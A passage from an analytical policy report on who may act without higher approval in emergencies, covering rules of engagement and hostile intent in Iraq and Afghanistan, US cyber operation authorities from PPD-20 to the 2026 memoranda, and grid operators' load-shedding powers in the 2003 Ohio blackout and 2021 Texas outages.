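| Somebody watches troops while talking on a phone | Could fire if other signs pointed to an imminent attack | Could not fire without specific information that the person was calling in an attack |
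| A known bomb-maker builds a device that could not reach troops for days | A lawful target, according to a German commander | Not a target for German troops, according to the same commander |

US forces interpreted self-defence most broadly in the early years in Iraq. One US commander told Gaston that "just having a shovel was enough". Several interviewees described a brief practice of leaving out wire or other bomb-making material and shooting whoever picked it up. In Helmand, in southern Afghanistan, US soldiers shot an unarmed man who was crossing a river with a yellow jerry can, because insurgents made bombs from such cans. He had no bomb-making materials. The soldiers then asked for permission to shoot anyone who came for the body, but their superiors refused. Elsewhere, a platoon commander mistook the sickles of four women cutting grass for weapons, and troops killed the women with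 an anti-tank missile.

Written orders could also broaden the grounds for shooting in self-defence. Before the second battle of Fallujah in 2004, commanders told US Marines that no force had been declared hostile and that they could shoot only in self-defence. But in the same orders, commanders told them to treat anyone openly carrying arms in the area as showing hostile intent, unless there was evidence to the contrary. As Corn points out, this let Marines attack a whole class of people on sight. It had much the same effect as declaring them hostile, but without the formal decision that the standing rules reserve for a few officials.

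Checkpoints were difficult because troops had to infer a driver's intent from the response to warnings. They learned to shout, dazzle the driver with a light or laser, show a weapon, reassess the threat and only then shoot. An Army lawyer told the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic that when a car kept coming, soldiers took this to mean that the driver had seen the warning shot, knew the rules and was deliberately breaking them. But another interviewee said that nine times out of ten, people who came too close weren't paying attention. Some had faulty brakes or no glasses, and one was rushing a pregnant woman to hospital.

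Nobody has published a count of the civilians killed because troops misread hostile intent. The clinic used United Nations figures for three kinds of operation in Afghanistan that often depend on such judgements: air strikes, searches (including night raids), and the defence of checkpoints and convoys. These operations killed 2,050 civilians between 2008 and 2013, about 70 percent of the civilian deaths that the UN attributed to the Afghan government's side. The total includes deaths caused by Afghan and allied forces, and deaths that had nothing to do with hostile intent. A 2013 US military study provides more direct evidence. It found that mistaking civilians for the enemy was the primary cause of civilian casualties, and that troops often made this mistake because they misread hostile intent.

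The clinic's report and Gaston's study are not fully independent, because Gaston reused interviews from the clinic's project. Some of the evidence is also anecdotal, and several interviewees described US troops who showed restraint. But US military studies reached similar conclusions about the cause of the deaths, and the military had little reason to exaggerate it.

Annual deaths in the three kinds of operation fell from at least 593 in 2008 to 186 in 2013, while the definition of hostile intent stayed the same. From 2009, NATO commanders limited air strikes in populated areas and changed how troops carried out night raids. Soldiers also learned about local habits, such as Iraqi farmers digging at night to avoid the heat. The figures are not adjusted for troop numbers or the intensity of fighting, so they cannot show how much of the fall came from better guidance. But they suggest that a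 state can reduce errors by telling responders more about the people they are likely to meet, even when the condition for using force is loosely defined.

The clinic wanted the Pentagon to make such guidance permanent and narrow the meaning of "imminent". Official interest seems to have weakened since then. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States helped found a multinational effort to protect civilians in combat but sent no delegation to its meeting at NATO headquarters in September 2026.

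Narrow rules also get people killed. A British soldier told Gaston that they meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Many European soldiers held back for fear of prosecution at home. In the Central African Republic, armed gangs knew that French troops could do little to intervene, and a human rights investigator said the gangs sometimes threw pieces of their victims' flesh at the soldiers.

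### Is it the soldier's own right?

Corn argues that the standing rules confuse a permission, which can be narrowed by whoever grants it, with an inherent right, which is harder to restrict. The drafters took the phrase "inherent right" from Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which concerns the self-defence of states, but many soldiers came to read it as a natural right of their own that overrides orders. In Corn's view, soldiers have no such right while carrying out a mission, because they act as agents of the state that trained and armed them. Their power to use force is public authority, and the state decides how far it extends.

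Corn also attributes some of the widening to the borrowed phrase. The United States has taken an increasingly broad view of when a country may strike before it is attacked. Because the rules apply one framework to countries, units and individuals, that broader view came to apply to platoons and single soldiers too. Corn would instead base the rules for small units and individuals on the domestic and human rights law that governs other state agents who use force.

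Lieutenant Michael Behenna took a detainee to a remote spot in the Iraqi desert, interrogated him at gunpoint without authorisation, and shot him dead. At his court-martial in 2009 he claimed self-defence, testifying that the detainee had thrown a piece of concrete and reached for the gun. The court convicted him, and an appeal court held that he had lost the right to defend himself by unlawfully assaulting the detainee. Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction, arguing that no one serving in a combat zone should automatically forfeit self-defence because their conduct was unauthorised. On Corn's account, soldiers should forfeit it when they step outside the state's authority, because they can no longer rely on that authority.

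Trumbull, a State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, agrees that a unit's right is separate from the nation's, and derives it from customary international law. If it were part of national self-defence, governments would have to report every use to the UN Security Council. But Trumbull is more open to a personal right. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, self-defence can exclude an individual's criminal responsibility, but taking part in a defensive military operation is not enough by itself. Trumbull infers that soldiers can also defend themselves in a private capacity.

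The usual argument against tighter rules is that hesitation gets people killed. In October 1983 a vehicle bomb at the US Marines' compound in Beirut killed 241 Americans. A Defense Department commission found that the mission statement, the original rules and the later use of two different rule cards had contributed to a mind-set that left the force less ready for such an attack.

Two military lawyers, John Cherry and Michael Rizzotti, make a different argument in the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021). They say the language of self-defence itself makes soldiers hesitate. In an armed conflict, troops may lawfully attack enemy fighters, and civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities. A soldier who thinks only in terms of self-defence may let a gunman walk away from a firefight, believing that the right to shoot ended when the shooting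 stopped. Cherry and Rizzotti would write rules that tell soldiers plainly whom they may attack in a war.

Their proposal fits well with Corn's wish to separate defence from attack, but it would not have helped the *Stark*. The United States was not at war with Iraq in 1987, so the crew could rely only on self-defence. Corn argues convincingly that the state grants the power, which explains why the instruction can let commanders restrict their soldiers. But his argument doesn't settle how wide the trigger should be, since a government that fully accepted it could still delegate broadly.

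### Drones over bases and cities

Hostile intent is hard to judge when a drone appears inside the United States, because its operator may be a spy, an attacker or a hobbyist. Air defence missions there follow the Standing Rules of Engagement, which let commanders use any lawful weapon that is not restricted. Troops guarding a base follow companion rules, which require the secretary of defense's approval for any weapon or tactic not already listed. Both sets of rules preserve the unit's right to defend itself, but a drone that is only filming might not pose an imminent threat of force.

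Congress has filled part of the gap. Section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code allows the secretary of defense to authorise military personnel to jam, seize or destroy drones that threaten certain sites, including those with nuclear missions. Since 2018, the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security have had a similar power against drones over cities, for designated places and events. Local police generally had no such power until the annual defence act signed in December 2025 extended it to state and local officers with federal training and certification. Two months later, Germany instead gave more power to its armed forces.

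In January 2026 the Pentagon announced guidance that let base commanders respond before a drone crossed the fence and classed unauthorised surveillance as a threat. This threshold is lower than an imminent attack. A mistake will usually do less harm than one at a checkpoint because a drone has nobody on board, although jamming or falling debris can still harm people nearby.

A base that has permission to defend itself still needs a suitable weapon. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that in November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected version of a memo meant to speed up the Pentagon's slow approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

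## How did US cyber commanders get authority to act without asking the president?

Cyber commanders received their authority through the secretary of defense. In 2012 President Obama allowed the secretary to act alone against a cyber attack, but only in an extreme emergency. In August 2018 President Trump replaced Obama's rules with a secret memorandum that let the secretary approve a wider range of operations and pass some of that power to Cyber Command, which runs the US military's operations on computer networks. In August 2026 Trump also let two officials in civilian departments approve operations against foreign criminals.

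### Obama's emergency clause

Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) as a top secret document, but Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked it in 2013. The directive, titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, did not cover network defence, meaning work that people do on their own computers or with the owner's consent. It dealt mainly with cyber effects operations (those that manipulate, disrupt or destroy computers or data) outside US government networks. Such an operation needed the president's specific approval if it was likely to have "significant consequences" or to affect computers inside the United States.

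The exception was an "Emergency Cyber Action", which the secretary of defense could order without that approval. Other heads of departments and agencies could do the same if they already had suitable legal powers. The action had to be defensive, and there had to be no time to ask the president.

The official also had to conclude that the action was necessary, under the international law of self-defence, to prevent imminent loss of life or significant damage "with enduring national impact". The damage had to threaten the government's essential functions, critical infrastructure such as power grids, or the mission of US forces. A foreign spy stealing a company's designs, or a propaganda campaign before an election, would rarely have met that standard.

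The official could use this authority only if neither network defence nor the police could deal with the attack in time, and the president had not already approved a more suitable measure. The reactor rule has a similar condition.

The limit on consequences was the hardest condition to apply. The action had to be reasonably likely not to have "significant consequences", which the directive defined as loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, serious harm to US foreign policy, or serious economic harm to the United States. Two of these depend on how a foreign government reacts, so a secretary with a few minutes to decide would have had to predict that reaction.

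If malware controlled from one rented server abroad had been about to shut down a power grid, the secretary could probably have ordered that server knocked offline. But if the malware had been controlled from a foreign army's network, disabling that network might have brought retaliation, so the secretary would have had to ask the president, however little time was left. The clause therefore covered only serious attacks that a limited response could stop.

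Under the remaining conditions, officials had to intend the action to be nonlethal "in purpose, action, and consequence", and to limit its size, scope and duration to what the threat required. The action had to comply with the Constitution and other law. Where practicable, officials had to coordinate first with ten named departments and agencies, including the State Department, the FBI and the CIA. If there was no time, they had to notify those agencies afterwards. They also had to report to the president, through the national security adviser, as soon as feasible. Actions likely to affect computers inside the United States had to meet further tests, including that military support to civilian authorities was unable to prevent the harm.

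Obama's staff had three months to report progress on the procedures, communications, exercises and training that the clause would need. But the clause gave the power only to department heads, so a Cyber Command officer who saw an attack coming still had to reach the secretary of defense, even though the secretary no longer had to call the president.

### Complaints about everything else

Most of the operations Cyber Command wanted to carry out were not emergency responses. The Day's *Trump gives the military more latitude to use offensive cyber tools* described how an operation to stop Russia from attacking US infrastructure would normally be approved. The State Department and the intelligence agencies vetted the plan in a review led by the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, and the president gave final approval. Aaron Hughes, a former Pentagon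 official for cyber policy, said, "We were hamstrung for so many things we felt were benign."

Senator Mike Rounds went further at a hearing in September 2018, saying PPD-20 had "virtually paralyzed" Cyber Command's offensive operations "outside of armed conflict", according to C4ISRNET's *It's a new era for cyber operations, but questions remain* (2018). During armed conflict, however, commanders could use any cyber operation that was part of a military action the president had already approved. In Iraq in 2017, for example, US forces disrupted communications at an enemy command post, which drove the enemy to backup sites that US forces had not known about and could then strike.

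The directive's wording helps explain why even plans that looked harmless could need the president's approval. Officials generally had to get consent from any country where they expected effects or whose computers they would use. Outside self-defence and approved military actions, only the president could waive that requirement, after a committee of senior officials recommended it. Hackers often route attacks through computers in countries uninvolved in the dispute. Switching off one of those computers without telling the country's government might need a presidential decision even if it did no visible damage.

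People who had run the process defended it. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, conceded that decisions were sometimes slow but denied that an ally's greater speed proved the United States was too cautious. Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber official, thought the Pentagon had caused some of its own delays. In CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations*, Jason Healey, a White House official under President George W. Bush, said a hurried operation could hit the wrong target, spread beyond the intended one, or take place during a diplomatic negotiation that the operators knew nothing about.

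The delays were probably real, even if "paralyzed" overstates them. Two of Trump's critics agreed that the process could be slow, and General Paul Nakasone, about to take over Cyber Command, told Congress in March 2018 that it was not perfect. But the complaints came mostly from people who wanted the Pentagon to have more authority, and they offered no figures on how many operations the process had blocked or for how long.

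### What NSPM-13 is known to allow

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) in mid-August 2018. Its text is still secret. The fullest official description came from Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's general counsel, in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*. Ney said NSPM-13 allows the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for "time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace".

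In Breaking Defense's *Trump Eases Cyber Ops, But Safeguards Remain* (2018), Brigadier General Alexus Grynkewich of the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the staff was working out which prescribed authorities to pass to Cyber Command. He insisted that civilian oversight remained intact. Another member of the staff said that some decisions would always stay with the president. Whoever received delegated authority could also decide how to coordinate an operation with other departments, a decision the National Security Council would otherwise have made.

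The upper limit on the delegated authority is known only from press reports. *The Pentagon's General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace* (Chesney, 2020) quotes one that describes the delegated operations as those below a "use of force", or below a level that would cause death, destruction or significant economic effects. Chesney, a law professor, points out that Ney's phrase "time-sensitive" could make the delegation narrower than outsiders had assumed. But Ney may have been describing only part of the delegation, and no official has said publicly how urgent an operation must be.

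The secret parts of NSPM-13 include most of what a reader would need to judge the delegation, such as what exactly triggers it, how far down the chain of command the power may pass, and whether it expires. Another secret memorandum, NSPM-21, reportedly amended NSPM-13. Even Congress waited more than 17 months to see the original memorandum, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long-Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*.

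The limit on "use of force" is uncertain. Ney said Pentagon lawyers ask whether an operation causes injury or damage that would count as force if a missile or a mine had caused it. Corrupting a bank's records might cause no physical damage, and Chesney thinks the Pentagon deliberately left open whether that could count. Ney also warned that the targeted country may see an operation differently. A commander could therefore stay within the delegation, as American lawyers read it, and still provoke the response the limit is meant to avoid.

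Commanders with delegated authority still need to know who attacked. International law lets a state respond to another state's unlawful act with countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful, but only against the state responsible. Ney said officials often could not establish quickly enough who was responsible or whether the act was unlawful, and that countermeasures would then be unavailable. Chesney suspects that the United States may sometimes respond anyway, reasoning that if the other state's act broke no rule, a response in kind doesn't either.

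Congress removed some other obstacles that same summer. The annual defence act approved proportional action in foreign networks against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran if any of them was waging an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" on the United States. It also classed clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which exempted them from the approval rules for covert action. Feaver and Geers favoured limiting cyber delegation mostly to defence for now, but Congress and Trump both went further.

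### The Russian troll factory

The best-known operation linked to the new policy targeted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose employees posed as Americans online to inflame political arguments. According to WorkScoop, Cyber Command reportedly knocked the company offline on the eve of the November 2018 midterm elections.

Two supporters of NSPM-13, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, who led a congressional commission on cyber policy, wrote to President Biden in April 2022 that its rules were "reportedly used with great effect" against Russian operations in 2018 and 2020. Defense One's *The Biden Administration Wants To Standardize How the U.S. Conducts Cyber Operations* published that passage, which gives no measure of the effect.

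Dave Weinstein, a former Cyber Command civilian, had proposed judging operations like this by how long they put the adversary out of action and whether they deter it from trying again. An interruption around election day might have stopped some last-minute posts, but by then the company had had months to reach voters. Even a politician who welcomed the policy told WorkScoop that he did not expect a bigger US cyber weapon to make Vladimir Putin give up. According to King and Gallagher's own letter, the United States used the policy against Russia again in 2020, so the first operation may not have deterred much.

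An unnamed official said in 2019 that Cyber Command had carried out "many more operations" since the new process began. As Lawfare pointed out, the official gave no numbers, and a count would measure activity, not results. Some of the reported work may not have needed the delegation. Cyber Command entered networks in Ukraine, Macedonia and Montenegro to help those countries find Russian intruders, and the old directive already allowed for operations with consent.

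The Internet Research Agency case is also a poor example of an emergency too fast for the president. Everyone knew the date of the election, and Nakasone had a team working on Russian interference by August. In the first section's inequality, T, the time needed to get a decision, was the weeks or months that an interdepartmental review might take. Avoiding that delay may still have made delegation worthwhile, but streamlining the review would have brought much of the same benefit, whereas no review is fast enough for an attack that will be over in minutes.

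### The fight in 2022

In early 2022 the Biden administration began to review NSPM-13. In CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities*, a source briefed on the plans called the delegation "unprecedented", because commanders outside combat are supposed to check with the White House before using a weapon. That overlooks the Standing Rules of Engagement, which let a captain fire in self-defence in peacetime without asking. The claim is stronger for operations that the United States starts itself, because a warship's captain has no standing permission to enter a foreign port and disable a vessel that might be used in an attack next month.

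The main dispute was over whom to tell about an operation. If Cyber Command wanted to take down a Russian server in an uninvolved country, someone had to decide whether to warn that country's government, and the State Department wanted more say in that decision. CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* reports that the Pentagon had become used to running operations with little consultation after an initial briefing.

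Supporters of more review worried about allies as well as enemies. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said that France and other NATO members disliked the idea that an American operation on their networks could drag them into somebody else's dispute. Daniel proposed a sliding scale, with more senior reviewers for operations that carried greater diplomatic risk, had more destructive effects, or were more likely to set a precedent that other countries would follow. Eisenhower's nuclear instructions similarly set tighter conditions as the risk of a wider war grew.

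Painter accepted that the military had to respond immediately if a "flaming ball of cyber death" was on its way. But most operations leave time to plan, and he wanted the White House to use that time to choose among cyber, economic and diplomatic measures. His distinction fits PPD-20's emergency clause fairly well, but not a delegation that also covers planned operations.

Corn, who had left Cyber Command in 2019, objected to "case-by-case determinations" at the National Security Council, which would defeat the purpose of delegating. He did not object in principle to telling third countries. Nakasone warned Congress that significant changes could affect the command's work, and Gallagher said nobody could seriously believe "more speed bumps" would help. John Bolton, who had pushed NSPM-13 through as Trump's national security adviser, said reversing it would put the country "at grave risk".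 In his memoir, however, he wrote that the Pentagon had wanted no oversight from anyone, including the White House.

Neither camp won outright. *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) quotes a May 2022 *Washington Post* report on the main change. Before the change, the Pentagon could override a State Department objection without explaining itself and without the White House knowing. Under the new terms, it would have to keep the State Department and the White House informed of Cyber Command's reasons for going ahead. According to that report, the State Department gained an explanation and a chance to appeal to the White House, but no veto.

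This places little burden on the Pentagon, since writing down a reason takes far less time than obtaining agreement. The White House can still intervene if it thinks the reason is bad. How well this works depends on when the explanation arrives, because the State Department can only complain if it comes after the operation. The timing is unclear from public accounts.

Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, thought the argument was badly framed because few people want the president to approve every operation or none. The effects of a cyber operation range from barely noticeable to severe, whereas a nuclear explosion is always grave. Lin wanted the government to say publicly which operations need the president's approval, starting with any that could affect an adversary's command of its nuclear weapons. An operation against satellites would need the president's approval only if it affected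 those nuclear systems. Publishing the list would mean giving up some secrecy, but commanders in a hurry would know where their authority ends, which NORAD's officers did not know on 11 September.

The review was still under way in July 2022, when Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber, said the government wanted a regular way to learn from each operation. In December 2025, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported that Trump's second administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13 and the rules for responding to major cyber attacks at home. Because NSPM-13 and any changes to it are secret, outsiders cannot tell which of Biden's terms survive.

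### Two officials who may say yes

The delegation that Trump signed on 12 August 2026 is much easier to examine, because only an annex is secret. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a programme in which private US companies hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The companies may spy on a group's computers or carry out cyber effects operations against them.

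Two executive directors run the programme, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security. Each may approve operations by their own department after coordinating with the other. Neither may approve an operation likely to have a "Critical Outcome", meaning death, serious injury, or an effect that amounts to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The public text does not specify who may approve such an operation.

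This ceiling is higher than the one in PPD-20. Several results that once required the president to decide now leave the decision with the directors.

| Likely result | PPD-20 (2012): president must approve | August 2026 memorandum: directors may not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of life | Yes | Yes |
| Serious injury | Not listed | Yes |
| Significant damage to property | Yes | Only if it amounts to a use of force or armed attack |
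| Significant retaliation against the United States | Yes | Not listed |
| Serious harm to US foreign policy | Yes | Not listed |
| Serious economic harm to the United States | Yes | Not listed |

The difference is partly reasonable, since a criminal gang has no army to retaliate with. But some gangs work with governments. The memorandum tells officials to assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly under its direction unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. This favours going ahead in doubtful cases, even though a mistake could mean an American attack on a foreign intelligence service. The programme's procedures must also consider other government interests, and the secret annex may add checks on this point.

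A company can start an operation only after the directors have reviewed it and given written approval and direction. If the company discovers that it has gone beyond the approved limits, for example by hitting a computer inside the United States, it must stop, limit how much of the data involved it keeps or shares, and immediately notify the National Coordination Center, the government body that manages the programme. The center then notifies the Department of Justice. Companies may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which they lose if they break their contract.

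Suppose a company approved to watch a ransomware gang sees that the gang is about to shut down a city's water supply. Under the memorandum, the company must report the threat at once. It may also take any defensive step that was already lawful, such as blocking the gang from networks it protects. But it may not disable the gang's servers until the directors approve that operation in writing, even if the attack will be over by then.

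So Trump delegated the approval of operations, not the first response to an attack. Two officials can decide instead of a meeting of many departments, which could save weeks. Nobody outside the government may act before they decide, and the public text has no equivalent of PPD-20's emergency clause. The directors could shorten the wait with standard forms, which the memorandum requires, and automation, which it encourages, but there will still be a wait unless the secret annex provides a quicker route.

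The programme also has a different legal basis from the military's. The main US hacking statute exempts the authorised "investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of law enforcement and intelligence agencies but does not mention the armed forces, so Ney had to argue that Congress never meant the statute to bind them. The August memorandum places the companies' work within federal law enforcement and uses nearly the same words as the exemption. But *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, warns that the statute may remain a concern for participating companies.

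Supporters think the government needs the companies' capacity. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the memorandum a "qualified, initial step" towards letting industry do far more. It notes that Google and Microsoft already have units that disrupt criminals within legal limits, and argues that private firms could add speed and scale. The Wiley briefing stresses that every operation belongs to the government, so the arrangement differs from "hack back", the long-debated idea of letting victims attack their attackers.

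Critics doubt that the programme is safe or that it will attract companies. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reported warnings that operations could escalate or strike the wrong party. Leonard Bailey, in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects the programme to struggle for recruits because executives of the companies big enough to make a difference are unlikely to accept legal and operational risks that nobody has properly defined. If he is right, the firms that do sign up may be smaller ones with less to lose, and the programme will not achieve the speed and scale that CSIS hopes for.

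Much depended on the operating procedures, which the directors had 60 days to write. These were to include minimum standards for companies and a method of checking that every target is a foreign criminal group. The directors must report on the programme's status within 180 days of the memorandum, by early February 2027, and every year after that.

### Ordering the owner to act

The government can often stop an attack by telling the owner of the threatened network what to do, without entering anyone else's computer. Trump strengthened this kind of power two months before the cybercrime memorandum, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), signed on 12 June. NSPM-12 covers national security systems, the computers that the government uses for military, intelligence and other classified work.

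Under NSPM-12, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) may issue an emergency directive to the head of any agency that owns such a system. The directive can require "any lawful action" in operating the system that would protect it, and it also covers systems that contractors run for the agency. The director doesn't need the president's approval and can act before an attack begins if there is a reasonably suspected weakness that poses a substantial threat, or intelligence that an adversary can attack and intends to.

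This trigger is far looser than the one in PPD-20, and there is a good case for that. The order applies only to the government's own systems, so it cannot harm a bystander abroad or start a conflict with another state. The agency can usually reconnect a system that it should not have disconnected. This makes C, the inequality's term for the harm done by a wrong action, smaller and easier to undo. C isn't zero, because a military operation under way may depend on the system. NSPM-12 bars measures that would impede military or intelligence activities, which may rule out the most drastic orders.

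The NSA director gives the order, but the agency has to carry it out, so the speed of the response still depends on whether the agency's staff are awake and able to act. An agency security chief who already had permission to disconnect a system could act sooner than one who waits for an NSA directive.

NSPM-12 also lets a committee issue protective orders. Its four members represent the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the White House budget office and the NSA, and a member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. The committee may act on any known or reasonably suspected threat. The NSA director can act faster alone, but must find the threat substantial when acting on a suspected weakness.

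Trump applied the same division to orders already in force. The White House's *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security* (2022), which NSPM-12 replaced, had expanded the NSA director's role. The committee had 90 days to decide which of the director's longer-term binding orders to keep and to reissue those as its own. Emergency directives were exempt, so the NSA director kept sole control of them.

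## What may a grid operator order without permission, and do operators use it?

A North American grid operator may cut off as many customers as necessary to keep the rest of the grid running, without asking a regulator or an elected official and without an emergency order from the Energy Secretary. Eisenhower's commanders overseas, by contrast, had to try to reach the president first.

A transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines in one area. A balancing authority keeps generation equal to demand from moment to moment. A reliability coordinator monitors a wider region and can give orders to both. One organisation can hold more than one of these roles, as the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) does for most of the state. Local distribution companies own the wires that reach homes, and their staff are often the ones who switch the power off.

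The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules for grid operators, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves those rules for the United States.

### A duty to act and a duty to obey

Under IRO-001-4, a standard that NERC (2015) submitted to FERC, every reliability coordinator must act to protect its area, either directly or by instructing others. NERC's *TOP-001-6* places the same duty on transmission operators and balancing authorities. An operator who does nothing can therefore be breaking the rules, as can a US unit commander who does nothing under attack.

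Whoever receives an instruction must carry it out unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A company that can't comply must tell whoever gave the instruction. It can't refuse just because it thinks the order is unwise or expensive.

A grid operator's instructions are binding at all times, not only in emergencies. FERC had asked for this. Recipients must obey whether or not they agree that an emergency has begun, which avoids an argument that could waste minutes.

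A separate standard, *EOP-011-4*, requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to have written emergency plans, which their reliability coordinator reviews. The plans must provide for manual load shedding fast enough for the emergency and avoid, as far as possible, cutting circuits that the grid itself depends on. Local companies that would carry out the load shedding need their own plans.

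The same standard defines three alert levels for power shortages. At level 1, every available generator is in use. At level 2, the balancing authority can no longer meet expected demand and calls on customers to use less. At level 3, it can't maintain minimum reserves, and power cuts are imminent or under way. A reliability coordinator may declare level 3 without first declaring the lower levels.

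None of the three standards limits how many customers an operator may cut off or for how long, and none has an expiry date. All three versions appear to be current. ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that enforces NERC's rules, listed the standards taking effect in April and July 2026 in its *CMEP March 2026 Update Letter* (2026) and *CMEP July 2026 Update Letter* (2026), and neither list includes a replacement. Ontario is phasing in EOP-011-4 more slowly, and the standard's requirements for emergency plans become fully enforceable there in March 2027, according to IESO's *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026* (2026).

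### Ohio, 14 August 2003

Operators had much the same authority in 2003, under earlier NERC policies. The official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, found that dispatchers at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had the authority and the responsibility to cut off customers in an emergency, but they did not cut off any.

FirstEnergy's alarm software failed at 2:14 p.m., and the control room didn't notice. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the main lines supplying the Cleveland area touched overgrown trees and shut down. Their power shifted to smaller lines, which overloaded and began to fail. At 4:05:57 another main line, Sammis-Star, disconnected, and the failures then spread too fast for anyone to stop.

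The task force estimated that cutting 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that moment would have averted the wider blackout. The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006). The cut would have been about one-fortieth of that demand. Some areas had no power for up to four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. The investigators' modelling suggests that a smaller cut of 500 to 1,000 MW, made before 3:41, would have kept Sammis-Star in service.

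The operators didn't act mainly because they didn't know what was happening, even though other people kept telling them. A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), called about a line that had tripped, and the operators replied that they had seen no alarms. A nuclear plant called three times about voltage swings, the last time to warn that it was about to shut down. At 3:56 another grid operator reported that the Sammis-Star line was overloaded, and FirstEnergy's staff concluded that "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

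FirstEnergy's operators rarely shared these clues with each other. One sat across the hall from the others, and each kept a separate handwritten log. At about 3:45 the shift supervisor told a manager that it looked as if they were losing the system. They had 20 minutes left to act, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency. The operators had learned on the job, without simulator training, and had never been through a major disturbance.

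FirstEnergy's operators probably could not have cut 1,500 MW in 20 minutes even if they had decided to. The company could switch off only a few of its circuits remotely. It had designed its plan for a shortage of generation rather than for overloaded lines. In a shortage, there is time to send staff out to rotate the cuts between neighbourhoods. NERC later required the company to be able to cut 1,500 MW within ten minutes of an instruction.

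The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force listed FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, MISO, among the organisations with authority to shed load, but wrote elsewhere that MISO lacked clear authority to do what was needed. NERC told MISO to check whether its agreements with its members allowed it to order load cuts.

### Would protection from lawsuits have helped?

The task force recommended that legislators and regulators protect anyone who sheds load under approved guidelines from lawsuits, and say publicly that shedding load is not a sign of operator failure. It worried that companies and individual operators might otherwise hesitate for fear of being sued or retaliated against.

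Fear of the consequences could plausibly keep operators from responding to an emergency, but the events in Ohio don't support this, because the operators there didn't know there was an emergency. Better evidence comes from cases after 2007, when NERC's standards became mandatory, in which operators knew about the problem and still delayed. The law firm White & Case summarises several in its *NERC Case Notes*.

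In February 2008 the western utility PacifiCorp suddenly lost about 2,800 MW of generation. It waited 92 minutes before ordering cuts to customers' power, then requested 300 MW of cuts and got 183 MW. In June 2010 AEP left a line in Michigan above its emergency rating for more than three hours while its staff tried to relieve it by switching, which helped only slightly. A small Louisiana power authority had never authorised its operators to order manual cuts.

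These cases come from a list of violations, so they can't show how often operators act correctly. The summaries also don't explain why the operators waited. The operators may have feared lawsuits, or they may have hoped that a less painful measure would work.

Some grid operators already have considerable legal protection. IESO (2021), a comparison of liability rules across North America by Ontario's grid operator, quotes the terms of PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States. Customers can't recover damages from PJM for an interruption unless it resulted from gross negligence or intentional misconduct. But those terms cover omissions as well as acts, so they also protect an operator who waits too long to cut power. The pressure to act comes from penalties. PacifiCorp agreed to pay $3.9 million for 23 violations, including its slow load shedding, and AEP paid $225,000 for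 ten violations connected with the Michigan incident.

### Texas, 15 February 2021

ERCOT's operators acted much faster. Extreme cold was shutting down power plants across Texas while people turned up their heating. North American grids run at 60 hertz (Hz), and this frequency falls when demand exceeds generation. If the frequency had stayed below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes, protective equipment would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the whole ERCOT grid.

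FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reconstructs the night in detail.

| Time (a.m.) | What ERCOT did | Total cuts ordered | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | Declared level 1 after reserves fell below 2,300 MW | None | 59.958 Hz |
| 1:07 | Declared level 2 after frequency stayed below 59.91 Hz for more than seven minutes | None | 59.868 Hz |
| 1:20 | Declared level 3 after reserves fell below 1,430 MW | 1,000 MW | 59.944 Hz |
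| 1:45 | Ordered more cuts | 2,000 MW | 59.820 Hz |
| 1:50 | Ordered more cuts | 5,000 MW | 59.496 Hz |
| 1:55 | Ordered more cuts | 8,500 MW | 59.306 Hz |
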